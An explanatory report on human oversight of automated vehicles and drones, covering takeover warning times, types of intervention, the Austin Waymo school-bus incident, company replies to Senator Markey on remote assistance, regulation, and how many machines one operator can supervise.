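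Nobody crashed, and both groups took about the same time to look up, put their hands on the wheel and switch off the automation. But drivers who got the earlier request began braking sooner, before the balloon car came back into view. Those who got the later request responded slightly later than drivers using cruise control. In a 2018 study of the same situation, about a third of drivers crashed after supervising a nearly perfect assistance system that gave them no warning, and some had expected the car to act.

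The comparison is good evidence for making takeover requests early and explicit. It is weaker evidence that takeovers are safe, because Pipkorn and colleagues had told participants to be ready to resume driving at any time. The sample was also small. If 8.7% of drivers would crash in this situation, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no crashes among the 33 who received a request.

### How far ahead must the warning come?

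At 30 metres a second (108 km/h), a car covers 150 metres during a five-second takeover. The driver then still has to deal with whatever lies ahead. If that means stopping, the warning distance is

*D* = *v*(*T* + *s*) + *v*²/(2*a*)

where *v* is the speed, *T* the takeover time, *s* the time the driver needs to settle before braking, and *a* the deceleration. With one second to settle and fairly firm braking at 3 metres per second squared, settling takes 30 metres and braking takes 150. The total depends on the driver:

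| Driver | Takeover time | Distance during takeover | Warning distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average in the meta-analysis | 2.72 s | 82 m | 262 m |
| Five-second takeover | 5 s | 150 m | 330 m |
| Ten-second takeover | 10 s | 300 m | 480 m |
| Slowest in Eriksson and Stanton's study | 25.7 s | 771 m | 951 m |

The 180 metres for settling and braking equal six seconds of travel at the original speed. Six seconds also happens to be the average margin, beyond the takeover itself, that Liang and colleagues calculated from the time budgets recommended by researchers. These budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds. The most common one in experiments, 7 seconds, would cover only 210 metres at that speed.

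A warning distance of 951 metres may be excessive for an emergency, because nobody had told the slowest driver to hurry. But Eriksson warns that a short lead time, such as seven seconds, could make drivers swerve or brake harshly when nothing is wrong, endangering the traffic around them. In ordinary handovers, such as at a planned motorway exit, the car can easily give a kilometre's notice.

Most of the extra time from an earlier warning is useful to the driver. A 2019 review that Pipkorn and colleagues cite estimated that each additional second of warning lengthens the takeover by only 0.27 seconds, so ten more seconds would give the driver about seven more to prepare. The estimate comes mainly from short, urgent warnings and may not hold for long ones. Drivers may also dismiss a request as a false alarm if it comes too early.

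Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict each driver's takeover time and add a margin. The best-tested predictors are the driver's physical readiness and where the driver is looking. These are easy to measure but poor evidence that the driver understands the situation, so the margin has to cover cases where the prediction is badly wrong.

Hazards that the car cannot foresee are harder to handle. A map can show a motorway exit well in advance, but a car has to detect a fallen load with sensors that typically reach a few hundred metres at most. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two real cars in situations that exceeded their lane-keeping ability. The cars issued takeover requests only about half a second before they left the lane, which is too late for almost any driver.

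### Interventions short of taking over

Manual control is only one way to intervene. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, defines an intervention as a temporary change to an automated process, which then resumes. One of his examples is a self-parking car, and the table extends it to five kinds of intervention:

| Intervention | Example | What the person needs to know |
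|---|---|---|
| Pause | Hold still while children walk past | That waiting here is safe |
| Veto | Refuse the chosen parking space | That the plan is bad, and what the car will do instead |
| Correct | Make the car keep further from a tree | What the car has got wrong |
| Redirect | Send the car to another space | That the other space is suitable |
| Full manual control | Park by hand | The car's position, motion and surroundings, continuously |

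Herrmann ranks interventions by how much planning they require. Pausing is level 1 of 6. Manual control is level 2, since driving is largely routine. Changing a rule or threshold is level 3, because the person has to anticipate its effects. The higher levels cover experimenting with the system, changing its future behaviour, and changing several processes at once.

This order makes sense for someone with time to think, but under time pressure manual control belongs near the top. It requires an up-to-date picture of everything around the vehicle, and the person must keep acting correctly until the danger has passed, whereas a pause needs one correct judgement. Where a pause is safe, it also gives the person time to prepare for a more demanding intervention. Herrmann derived the levels by analysis, not experiment, and acknowledges that nobody has yet built a complete interface of this kind.

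Herrmann also distinguishes intervening from pressing an emergency stop, which shuts the system down and may require an awkward restart. Some lorry drivers switch off their automatic braking near motorway slip roads, because cars merging closely in front can trigger it unnecessarily, and they sometimes forget to switch it back on. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the automatic braking for a set time, then restores it and notifies the driver. The notification is essential because the button adds a new mode, and drivers could otherwise be confused about whether the braking is active.

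### When is it better to stop?

A vehicle that can reach a minimal risk condition by itself doesn't depend on a human response. If the car in the earlier calculation detects an obstacle 300 metres away, it can request a takeover and wait four seconds, covering 120 metres. If nobody has responded, it can brake over the next 150 metres and stop 30 metres short of the obstacle. The slowest driver would still have been more than 20 seconds from taking over.

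Stopping is clearly better than a handover when the driver may be asleep or absent, or when the hazard is too close for a slow driver to take over in time, provided that the vehicle has somewhere safe to stop. If *q* is the chance that the driver fails to take over in time and *H* is the harm that would follow, stopping is better when its expected harm is less than *qH*. When 2% of drivers would fail, for example, the expected harm of stopping must be less than 2% of the harm of a failed handover. Stopping in a lay-by probably meets that condition, but stopping in a live motorway lane may not.

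Suppose a car stops in its lane just beyond a bend, and a driver approaching from behind at 30 metres a second first sees it from 100 metres away. With a two-second reaction time and hard braking at 6 metres per second squared, the driver needs 135 metres to stop, and would hit the stationary car at about 20 metres a second, or 74 km/h. A level crossing or a smoke-filled tunnel is an equally bad place to stop.

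In such places, a car whose sensors and steering still work should usually continue slowly to a safer spot. If the sensors have failed, continuing may be more dangerous than stopping, so designers need a different fallback for each kind of failure. A car that waits ten seconds at motorway speed for its driver to take over travels 300 metres and could pass the last good place to pull over.

A ship can often wait in open water while an operator takes over, but in a narrow channel the current may carry it aground. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in flight.

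### What drone pilots say about stepping in

Researchers at the University of Southampton and the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) interviewed nine pilots of medium and large drones for *Avoiding automation surprise* (Grindley, Phillips and colleagues, 2025). They asked each pilot about one occasion when the pilot had decided to intervene and another when the system had prompted them to. None of the events ended in a crash.

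In three of the nine interventions that pilots initiated, they were dealing with a fault that the aircraft had not yet reported. Experiments on takeover requests leave out the time a pilot needs to notice such a fault, because they measure from when the signal sounds. Drone pilots have fewer cues than pilots on board, since they cannot feel the aircraft move or hear its engine change. But safety pilots standing near the aircraft could see and hear such changes, and used them to decide what to do.

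Several pilots described automation surprise. One said that functions for holding speed or height could seem to be "doing the opposite to what you asked for", which made the pilot want to take control until they realised what was happening. That urge can lead to an unnecessary takeover, so a faster response is not always better. Another pilot did not trust the aircraft during one event "because I don't know what it's doing".

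Grindley and colleagues make 11 recommendations, several of which are about noticing trouble before an alarm sounds. Displays should show trends as well as current values, mark data that is out of date, and show safe limits so that pilots do not have to remember them. Designers should also consider using sound or touch, and training should include gradual failures of sensors and communications.

Many of the pilots said they could not fly their aircraft by hand, so they had to work through the automation. One commanded extra airspeed because the aircraft might be acting on bad sensor data, which in Herrmann's terms is a correction. Another let an automatic protection feature operate instead of taking back control.

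For some failures, the response was already in place before take-off. One pilot whose aircraft had lost an engine knew that it had pre-planned fail-safe heights and that an airbag and parachute would deploy. The right fallback depends on the aircraft. Another pilot pointed out that a fixed-wing drone can glide after losing its engine, but a drone with several rotors may be lost if one fails.

These interviews show where interventions become difficult but do not provide takeover times. The pilots recalled events that had ended well, and more than half flew Reaper drones for the Royal Air Force. Crews who lost an aircraft might describe different problems.

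### A ground vehicle that stops and asks

Andersson and Othman (2026) tested takeover requests for an uncrewed ground vehicle in *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. Their 33 participants watched simulated journeys in which a drone flew about ten seconds ahead of the vehicle. The vehicle stopped at possible obstacles. In one of the two missions, it also asked participants whether they wanted to take over or let it continue by itself.

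In the trials analysed, the route was always clear. The drone's earlier picture sometimes agreed and sometimes showed a lorry or fallen logs in the way. Participants chose to take over in 7.6% of cases (about 10 of 132) when the two views agreed and in 31.8% (about 42 of 132) when they conflicted. The conflict roughly quadrupled takeovers, although the vehicle could have continued safely every time.

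The average decision took 3.57 seconds, with a standard deviation of 3.06, so some people took much longer. Conflicting pictures did not significantly lengthen the decision. However, in some trials the drone's earlier picture reappeared several seconds before the request, so participants could start deciding before timing began. They never drove the vehicle, so the 3.57 seconds mainly cover understanding and deciding. A real takeover would add the time needed to act and regain stable control.

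Since the vehicle had already stopped, a slow answer only lengthened the stop. If the vehicle has stopped somewhere safe, this is a considerable advantage over a car that sends its request while approaching a hazard at speed. A remote operator would also have to allow for delay in the video link.

Participants felt more responsible when the vehicle asked them to decide than when it gave them no way to intervene, with average ratings of 3.85 and 2.94 out of 7. Their mental workload was about the same. Nearly all wanted to keep the drone's view despite its errors, mostly because it helped them prepare.

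Several participants were unsure how old the drone's picture was, and two thought the drone was following the vehicle. An operator who mistakes an old picture for a live one may take over to avoid a lorry that has already left, or send the vehicle towards one that has just arrived. Andersson and Othman recommend displaying the time difference between the two views. This would give the operator a reason to trust the more recent view, although it would not show which one is right.

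## What happens when a vehicle asks a remote operator for help?

A robotaxi has no driver on board to take over, so its software sends requests for help to an operator in an office, who has to answer within seconds. In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies that develop driverless cars and trucks how they organise this work. Their replies describe it in unusual detail, although the companies withheld some of the most useful figures.

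### Monitoring, assistance and driving

People at a distance can monitor a vehicle, assist it or drive it, and one job may combine these.

| | Who usually notices a problem | What the person sends | Who steers and brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote monitoring | The person | Nothing, unless something looks wrong | The vehicle |
| Remote assistance | The vehicle | Information, an approval or a suggested path | The vehicle |
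| Remote driving | Either | Steering, braking and acceleration commands | The person |

Aurora's remote staff can assist its driverless trucks but cannot steer, brake or accelerate them, according to Interiano (2026) in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. If nobody answers a truck's request, the truck should carry out a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. Staff at the robotaxi company Zoox monitor its fleet but, according to the company's letter, give guidance only when a vehicle requests it.

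Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort, to move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. In its reply to Markey, Tesla says that an operator can take control only when the car is stationary or barely moving, and that the software then limits the speed to 10 mph.

Waymo says it has never used remote driving. However, it has a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph, at a fixed steering angle, to get it off a fast road and onto the shoulder. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training. A prompt that sets both the speed and the steering angle is very close to driving, even if the car's software carries it out.

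Remote assistance can't move every car. In the confusion after a shooting, a police officer in contact with Waymo got into one of its cars and took nearly a minute to disengage the software and drive it into a parking garage, according to Axios. Remote staff also have duties other than answering a car's requests for help. The NTSB reports that after a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026, an agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

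### One request from start to finish

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car approaching roadworks where the traffic cones stand in an unusual pattern. Combined with the company's letter to Markey, it shows how a request proceeds:

1. The software cannot tell which lane the cones close, so it sends a question.
2. Waymo's system passes the question to a free agent who holds a certificate for that type of request.
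3. The agent sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected. The agent can also rewind to see what happened earlier.
4. Meanwhile, the car continues to analyse the scene. Waymo says that cars settle the vast majority of their questions before an agent replies.
5. If the car still needs help, the agent marks the closed lane. In harder cases, an agent can tell the car to use a particular lane or propose a path for it.
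6. The car compares the advice with what its sensors now detect, and follows it, delays it or rejects it.
7. The agent returns to the pool and waits for a question from another car.

The exchange usually takes a few seconds. In one of Waymo's videos, a car waits before following a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it.

Waymo relies heavily on step 6 for safety, but the check works better for some kinds of advice than others. A car can test a suggested path because it can detect obstacles, such as cyclists, without help. It is much harder for the car to check the answer to a factual question, such as which lane the cones close, because it asks when it cannot reliably determine the answer itself.

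For some questions, the car waits for an answer before proceeding. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that when a car asks whether it can cross a junction where the traffic lights are out, it waits for an agent's reply. The company calls the reply advice, but in these cases it works as permission.

### The Austin school bus

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin, Texas, illegally passed a school bus after a remote agent gave it a wrong answer (NTSB, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026).

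At about 7.55 in the morning, the westbound bus stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. The street has two through-lanes in each direction and no central divider, and Texas law required drivers to stop. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

An empty Waymo travelling east in the lane nearer the centre was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with its stop arms out. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed in the eastbound lane to the Waymo's right before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. Six vehicles, including the Waymo, passed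 the bus without a crash.

The NTSB released these findings on 3 March 2026. In September it still described them as preliminary, and it has not determined a cause. The safety engineer Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The investigation also covers similar incidents, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that it has grown to include one on 25 March.

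Waymo had already tried to fix its cars' behaviour around school buses through a recall, described in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which was published by the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo explained that its software tries not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. After an update changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour, cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that they were in its way and moved off. Waymo installed a correction in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. Its explanation did not involve remote agents, so the January incident may have had a different cause.

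NHTSA has since questioned whether the correction worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November the agency opened a review of 2,895 vehicles because most of the known incidents had happened after the update. In one incident in Austin, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a pupil was crossing the street.

Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is encouraging, but a citation depends on someone recording the offence. Koopman points out that Austin's buses carry enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta rely on witnesses.

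### Why might the agent have answered "No"?

Neither the NTSB nor Waymo has explained the agent's answer or described what was on the screen. The explanations below are inferences from the sequence of events and Waymo's general account of its tools.

The wording of the question may have contributed. It covers both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, so an agent could answer "No" because the vehicle looks like another kind of bus, the lights seem to be off, or the signals are hard to make out. The wording also doesn't indicate that the car will pass the bus if the agent answers "No".

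A better screen would show that the car has stopped for a school bus and have the agent report only whether the stop arms are out. The agent could choose "out", "folded" or "can't tell", with a note that "folded" will let the car proceed. Any other answer, or no answer, would keep the car stopped. The NTSB does not report whether the agent had a way to express doubt.

The agent's view may have been poor despite the good weather. Traffic in the lane beside the bus could have briefly hidden the stop arms, and the agent could have looked while the flashing lights were off. Rewinding the video would help with both problems, but it takes time, and Waymo measures its agents on handling time as well as correctness. An enlarged view of the bus that automatically replayed the last few seconds would give the agent the evidence without the need to rewind.

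An out-of-date picture is a less likely explanation. The stop arms were still out when the Waymo drove past, so a picture from several seconds earlier should also have shown them, unless it was taken before the bus extended them.

The other cars may have misled the agent. Drivers who pass a stopped school bus usually do so because its signals are off, but the four who passed this one before the agent replied were all wrong to do so. The passing cars may also have affected the software. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that they prompted the Waymo's question, though the NTSB's own page gives only the order of events. If the passing cars influenced both the software and the agent, the agent was not an independent check on the software.

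#### Should the car have checked the answer?

The Waymo had stopped for the bus by itself, so its software presumably had some evidence that the signals were active. The software should give less weight to an agent's "No" the stronger that evidence is and the more often agents are wrong.

Suppose the software is 90% sure that the signals are active, and agents answer correctly 98% of the time. In 1,000 such stops:

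| | Agent answers "Yes" | Agent answers "No" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals active | 882 | 18 | 900 |
| Signals off | 2 | 98 | 100 |
| Total | 884 | 116 | 1,000 |

Of the 116 "No" answers, 18 (about 16%) are wrong. If the software had been only 50% sure, 2% of the "No" answers would be wrong. An answer from an agent who is right 98% of the time can therefore still be a weak reason to drive on when the car has good evidence against it.

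The harm from each mistake matters too. Waiting unnecessarily behind a bus delays the car by perhaps a minute, while passing one wrongly could kill a child. A 16% chance of error is far too high to justify passing, and 2% probably is as well. The car could instead wait until its cameras detect that the stop arms have folded, or ask another agent.

In the 90% case, if two agents made mistakes independently and both answered "No", they would be wrong only about 0.4% of the time. But two agents who had watched the same cars drive past would probably tend to make the same mistake, so the real gain would be smaller.

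Waymo could also have kept its cars from having to ask a remote operator about school buses. Koopman reports that the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating during school bus hours and that it refused. He also suggests putting safety drivers in the cars, or using the online apps that track school buses to keep the cars away from them. Waymo would lose some business with these measures, but none of them relies on a remote operator in Michigan reading a stop arm correctly within seconds. Koopman offers them as topics for discussion and warns against guessing the cause before the NTSB has finished its investigation.

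### What the companies told the Senate

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by Senator Edward J. Markey's office in March 2026, reports that all seven companies (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene.

The companies gave several reasons in their letters. Waymo called the figures trade secrets and argued that a raw count of requests reveals little, because its cars resolve most of them before anyone answers. It also said that requests per mile had fallen over time. May Mobility said that companies count sessions differently, so comparisons could mislead. Motional gave no overall rate but said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now.

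The difference Waymo correctly draws between requests and answers is a reason to publish counts of both. Its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week. If agents answered one question per 100 miles and got 0.1% wrong, they would give 40 wrong answers a week. At one question per 10,000 miles and the same error rate, they would give about two every five weeks. Nobody outside the company can tell which rate is closer to the real one. The public would also need to know how often agents are wrong and how often the cars reject their advice.

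Every company assured Markey that its vehicles would disregard dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that a robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk", even if the agent had been looking at an old picture. Markey's office replied that the Austin incident casts doubt on such assurances. It does, at least for advice about facts, because the car acted on an answer that conflicted with reality while the evidence was directly in front of it. The incident is weaker evidence about whether the vehicles can avoid collisions, since the NTSB does not report that anyone was in the Waymo's path.

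Markey's office also asked whether the agent in the Austin incident had a US driving licence. The agent very probably did, because they worked in Michigan and Waymo requires all its agents to hold a driving licence. The office criticised Waymo, the only company with remote staff overseas, for employing about half of its agents in the Philippines, where they need only a local licence. There may be good reasons to restrict overseas staffing, but the Austin incident is not evidence for them, because the agent was in the US.

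### Which delay matters?

Markey's office also compared network delay, the time a signal takes to travel between the vehicle and the remote worker. Average one-way delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds.

| Company | Average one-way delay | Worst case | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | Not given | No |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms | No |
| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | Not given | No |
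| Nuro | 200 ms | Not given | No |
| Tesla | Not given | Not given | Up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad (medians) | Not given | No |
| Zoox | Not given | 333 ms | No |

These fractions of a second matter a great deal for remote driving. If video takes 300 milliseconds to reach an operator and a command takes 80 to return, as on Motional's link, a car at 30 mph would travel about 5 metres during those 380 milliseconds, in addition to the distance it covers while the operator reacts. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, it would travel 1.7 metres. A low speed limit is therefore a sensible precaution. Tesla did not disclose its delays, although it has the most reason of any company to do so. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established a comparable limit for remote assistance.

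For advice, the age of the information when the car acts on it matters most. This includes the network delay, the wait for a free agent, and the time the agent takes to study the scene and answer. If the wait is 2 seconds, the agent takes 5, and the network adds 0.3 for the round trip, the car acts on information that is 7.3 seconds old. Moving the agent from the Philippines to Michigan would save 0.2 seconds, but giving the agent a clearer question or picture could easily save more.

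Waymo's network delay is two-thirds longer for overseas operators than for domestic ones, as Markey's office says, but this makes little difference to an exchange that lasts several seconds. Queues can add much more time, and a faster network would not have helped the Waymo cars that waited for answers during the San Francisco power cut.

Outdated advice from a remote operator can be dangerous however fast the network is. In seven seconds, a pedestrian can step into a path that was clear when the operator approved it. The vehicle therefore has to check the path again just before it moves, and the operator's answer should expire after a set time or when the scene changes. May Mobility says its system already blocks expired commands. If the connection fails completely, most of the companies rely on the vehicle to reach a minimal risk condition by itself.

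### Who takes the blame?

In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the operator of an automated system can be blamed for a failure despite having had little control over it. She called such an operator a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and Elish argued that an operator who absorbs the blame protects the technology and its makers.

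The Tempe crash fits the idea fairly well, since prosecutors charged the driver and not Uber, although the driver had neglected a clear duty.

The Austin agent briefly had real influence, since a one-word answer apparently let the car proceed. But the agent had not written the question or designed the screen, and had no say in how much the software would rely on the answer or whether Waymo should operate while children were boarding buses. This limited control is consistent with Elish's idea.

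So far, however, the agent has not become a moral crumple zone in public, where most of the blame has gone to Waymo. NHTSA is reviewing the company's software, and the NTSB has not named the agent or attributed the incident to them. Texas law treats the owner of an automated driving system as the vehicle's operator when enforcing traffic rules.

Companies could still deal with remote agents' mistakes internally. Waymo says in its letter that it imposes "instant decertification for mistakes" and that an agent needs remedial training before returning to live work. May Mobility turns badly handled requests into training simulations and counsels the agent, but may dismiss someone whose errors continue or are severe enough. Aurora says it investigates what caused an error and may change its tools or processes as a result.

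Retraining an agent who misread a stop arm is reasonable, but if the company does nothing else, the next agent will get the same ambiguous question. Waymo has not said publicly what happened to the agent in this case or whether it has reworded the question.

Waymo's description of its system makes it hard to shift the blame onto the agent. The company says its software is always in control and can reject advice. If so, the software decided to pass the bus, and Waymo is responsible for the software. If the agent's answer actually determined whether the vehicle passed the bus, it is misleading to call that answer "advice".

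### What the rules require

Rules for remote operators vary widely between countries, and several are incomplete.

| Rules | What they require | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US federal road rules | No specific standards for remote assistance | – |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | A licensed company has to detect and deal with problems on journeys with nobody in charge on board | Full scheme planned for the second half of 2027 |
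| German autonomous driving law of 2021 | A named human role, the "technical supervisor", can approve manoeuvres and switch the driving system off | In force |
| IMO code for autonomous ships | Operators can understand, verify and override the system's decisions, with time to build situation awareness | Voluntary |

In the US, NHTSA can examine remote assistance when it investigates a suspected defect. In one investigation, it asked a company for the time of each request for remote help, the location of the person who helped and any delay. Some states go further. For example, Zoox's letter refers to Californian rules on training remote staff. Companies can also follow a voluntary industry standard, and Waymo says the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme against that standard in 2025.

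German law is the most specific about what the vehicle and its supervisor must exchange. If a vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must enter a minimal risk condition, propose a manoeuvre, and send the supervisor enough data to judge it. If the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre that would endanger someone, the vehicle must not carry it out.

Under an arrangement like this, the Austin car would have asked the agent to approve driving past a stopped school bus. Unlike a question about signals, that request would have made the consequences obvious. It still might not have prevented the mistake, because a vehicle that detects nobody in its path may classify the manoeuvre as harmless. Germany regulates remote driving under a separate ordinance, which took effect in December 2025 and allows it in approved areas for a five-year trial.

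The British law puts most of the responsibility on companies. One company is responsible for how the vehicle drives, and a licensed operator, which may be the same company, deals with problems during the journey. The Law Commission of England and Wales advised the government in 2023 that individual remote drivers should not be liable for problems beyond their control, such as a failed connection. This would give them some protection against becoming a moral crumple zone. The Act leaves much of the detail about remote staff to later regulations.

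The IMO's code keeps a ship's master responsible even when working from shore, which is far more than Waymo asks of its remote agents. A Waymo agent has no general power to override the car and only seconds to understand the scene. That may be acceptable if the car is safe without the agent, but an agent in this position cannot be the safeguard against the car's mistakes.

Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's use of remote assistance and is preparing legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. The Austin agent would very probably have complied with a law about licences and locations, although such a law would be easy to enforce. A more useful law would require companies to test their questions on agents before putting the questions into service, to report how often agents answer incorrectly, and to show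 what the vehicle does when an answer contradicts its sensors.

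## How many machines can one person oversee?

A remote agent who has finished helping one car is free to help another. Companies and armed forces rely on this to have a few people oversee many machines. Fan-out is the number of machines one operator can handle at a given level of performance. The simplest estimate of it uses neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a machine can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator takes to bring it back up to that level, including working out what is wrong.

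Suppose a survey drone works alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help. Each drone has a 10-minute cycle and takes up 1 minute of the operator's time in it, so the operator can attend to ten drones in turn. In general, the operator can handle as many machines as there are interaction times in one cycle:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

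For the drones, this is 9/1 + 1 = 10. The extra 1 is the drone the operator is helping while the other nine work alone.

An operator with ten of these drones would be busy all the time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance fell significantly once people were busy more than 70% of the time. Seven drones would keep the operator within that limit.

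### Adding the time that machines spend waiting

The basic formula leaves no room for delay. In practice a drone may wait in a queue because the operator is helping another one, or it may wait because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell add both delays to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each drone waits 2 minutes per cycle, fan-out drops from 10 to 9/(1 + 2) + 1 = 4.

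This formula makes good sense for problems that go unnoticed, because the operator is doing nothing useful in the meantime. It is harder to justify for queues, because the operator is busy with another drone during that wait and the formula has already counted that work. The lower figure is better understood as a penalty for leaving drones in trouble than as an exact count. Cummings and Mitchell offer it only as an upper limit.

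They tested the idea with 12 people, most of them military officers or trainees, who each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. The drones flew their planned routes by themselves. The operator had to change the plans when something unexpected happened and, in most versions, give the commands to arm and fire. Everyone did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 such changes and one with 13. There were four versions of the display, with three people using each:

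- a table of times and targets
- the same information as a coloured timeline
- the timeline with warnings of busy periods ahead and suggestions for avoiding them
- the timeline with automatic arming and firing, which the operator had 30 seconds to veto

Drones waited an average of 81.5 seconds while the operator worked on their problem, 35 seconds in the queue, and 263.7 seconds because the operator had not noticed the problem. For example, some operators forgot to fire and left a drone circling, and others let one fly into a danger zone. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting time in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one.

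Including the delays reduced the calculated fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. The reduction was smallest with automatic arming and firing, so even people with very little routine work lost over a third of their theoretical capacity.

The display with warnings and suggestions did badly, although its designers had meant the suggestions to reduce workload. Its users became fixated on smoothing out future busy periods, and fixing one conflict sometimes created another. In the busier session, their drones waited significantly longer, both in the queue and unnoticed, than the drones of people with automatic firing.

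Only three people used each display, so the differences between displays are only suggestive. Every participant had four drones. Capacity was calculated from the delays measured with those four, and the experiment did not test whether anyone could manage the calculated number.

*A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) finds older fan-out models too optimistic, partly because their variables combine what the robot can do with how the operator behaves. A drone's neglect time, for example, depends on the weather, the task and how much deterioration the operator will accept, as well as on the drone itself. In earlier simulations that Cummings and Mitchell reviewed, one person controlled from 1 to 12 aircraft.

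Experience outside the laboratory has been discouraging too. Cook and Smallman (2013), in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, note that an American attempt to have one crew control several Predator drones had limited success. They thought the control stations of the time already had difficulty supporting a single vehicle. Adding software to watch the other software gives the operator one more system to monitor.

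### When the machines need help together

Fan-out formulas work best when each machine's problems arise independently of the others'. In their work on robot teams, Crandall and Cummings (2007) explicitly assume that the robots perform independent tasks.

If the ten survey drones ask for help one minute apart, none of them waits. If a gust of wind upsets all ten at once, the first gets help immediately and the last waits 9 minutes, for an average wait of 4.5 minutes. The interaction time and the total work are the same in both cases. Putting the average wait into the second formula reduces the fan-out from 10 to under 3.

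#### Waymo's 43 cars per agent

Waymo said in February 2026 that it had about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. Agents answer requests and do not watch every car, so this ratio is not a fan-out in the usual sense. The 70 agents also include a team that deals with collisions and the emergency services, and the 3,000 cars are the whole fleet, some of which will be parked or charging at any time.

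Suppose that any of the 70 agents can answer any request, that each request takes one minute, and that on an ordinary day each car requests help once every two hours. The fleet then makes 25 requests a minute, which occupy 25 agents on average and leave 45 free, so a car almost never waits. If each agent instead served a fixed group of 43 cars, and requests came at random and varied in length around one minute, the average wait would be about half a minute, because a car's own agent would often be busy while others were idle.

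Now suppose something makes each car ask every ten minutes instead. That is 300 requests a minute, and the agents can answer only 70.

| Minutes since the surge began | Requests | Answered | Still waiting | Wait for the newest request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 70 | 230 | About 3 minutes |
| 2 | 600 | 140 | 460 | About 7 minutes |
| 3 | 900 | 210 | 690 | About 10 minutes |

A real backlog would grow somewhat more slowly, since a car already waiting does not send another request. But even if the surge ended after three minutes and requests fell back to 25 a minute, the agents would reduce the backlog by only 45 requests a minute and would need another 15 minutes to clear it. The ratio of cars to agents stays the same throughout, so it is a poor guide to how well the service will cope with a surge.

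### The San Francisco power cut

Something like this probably happened on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests and a backlog.

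The table combines the company's later filing to California's utilities regulator with *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | Waymo's cars start to meet dark traffic lights, at first without notable trouble |
| 2.20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking the road |
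| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests rise far above normal and agents take longer to answer |
| 5.14 pm | An ambulance sets out; a stationary Waymo blocks it and it arrives 40 minutes late |
| About 5.55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives more reports of problem vehicles than at any other time that day |

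According to Waymo, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The cars drove on by themselves after over 96% of these stops, and staff or others had to retrieve them after the rest. Ordinary congestion caused some of the stops, so the total overstates the effect of unanswered requests.

SFMTA, the city's transport agency, counted 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday, but its staff were too busy to record everything. Seven of the incidents involved Waymos blocking public transport, and one bus or tram was 41 minutes late. The agency admits it is hard to separate the effects of stranded cars from those of the power cut itself.

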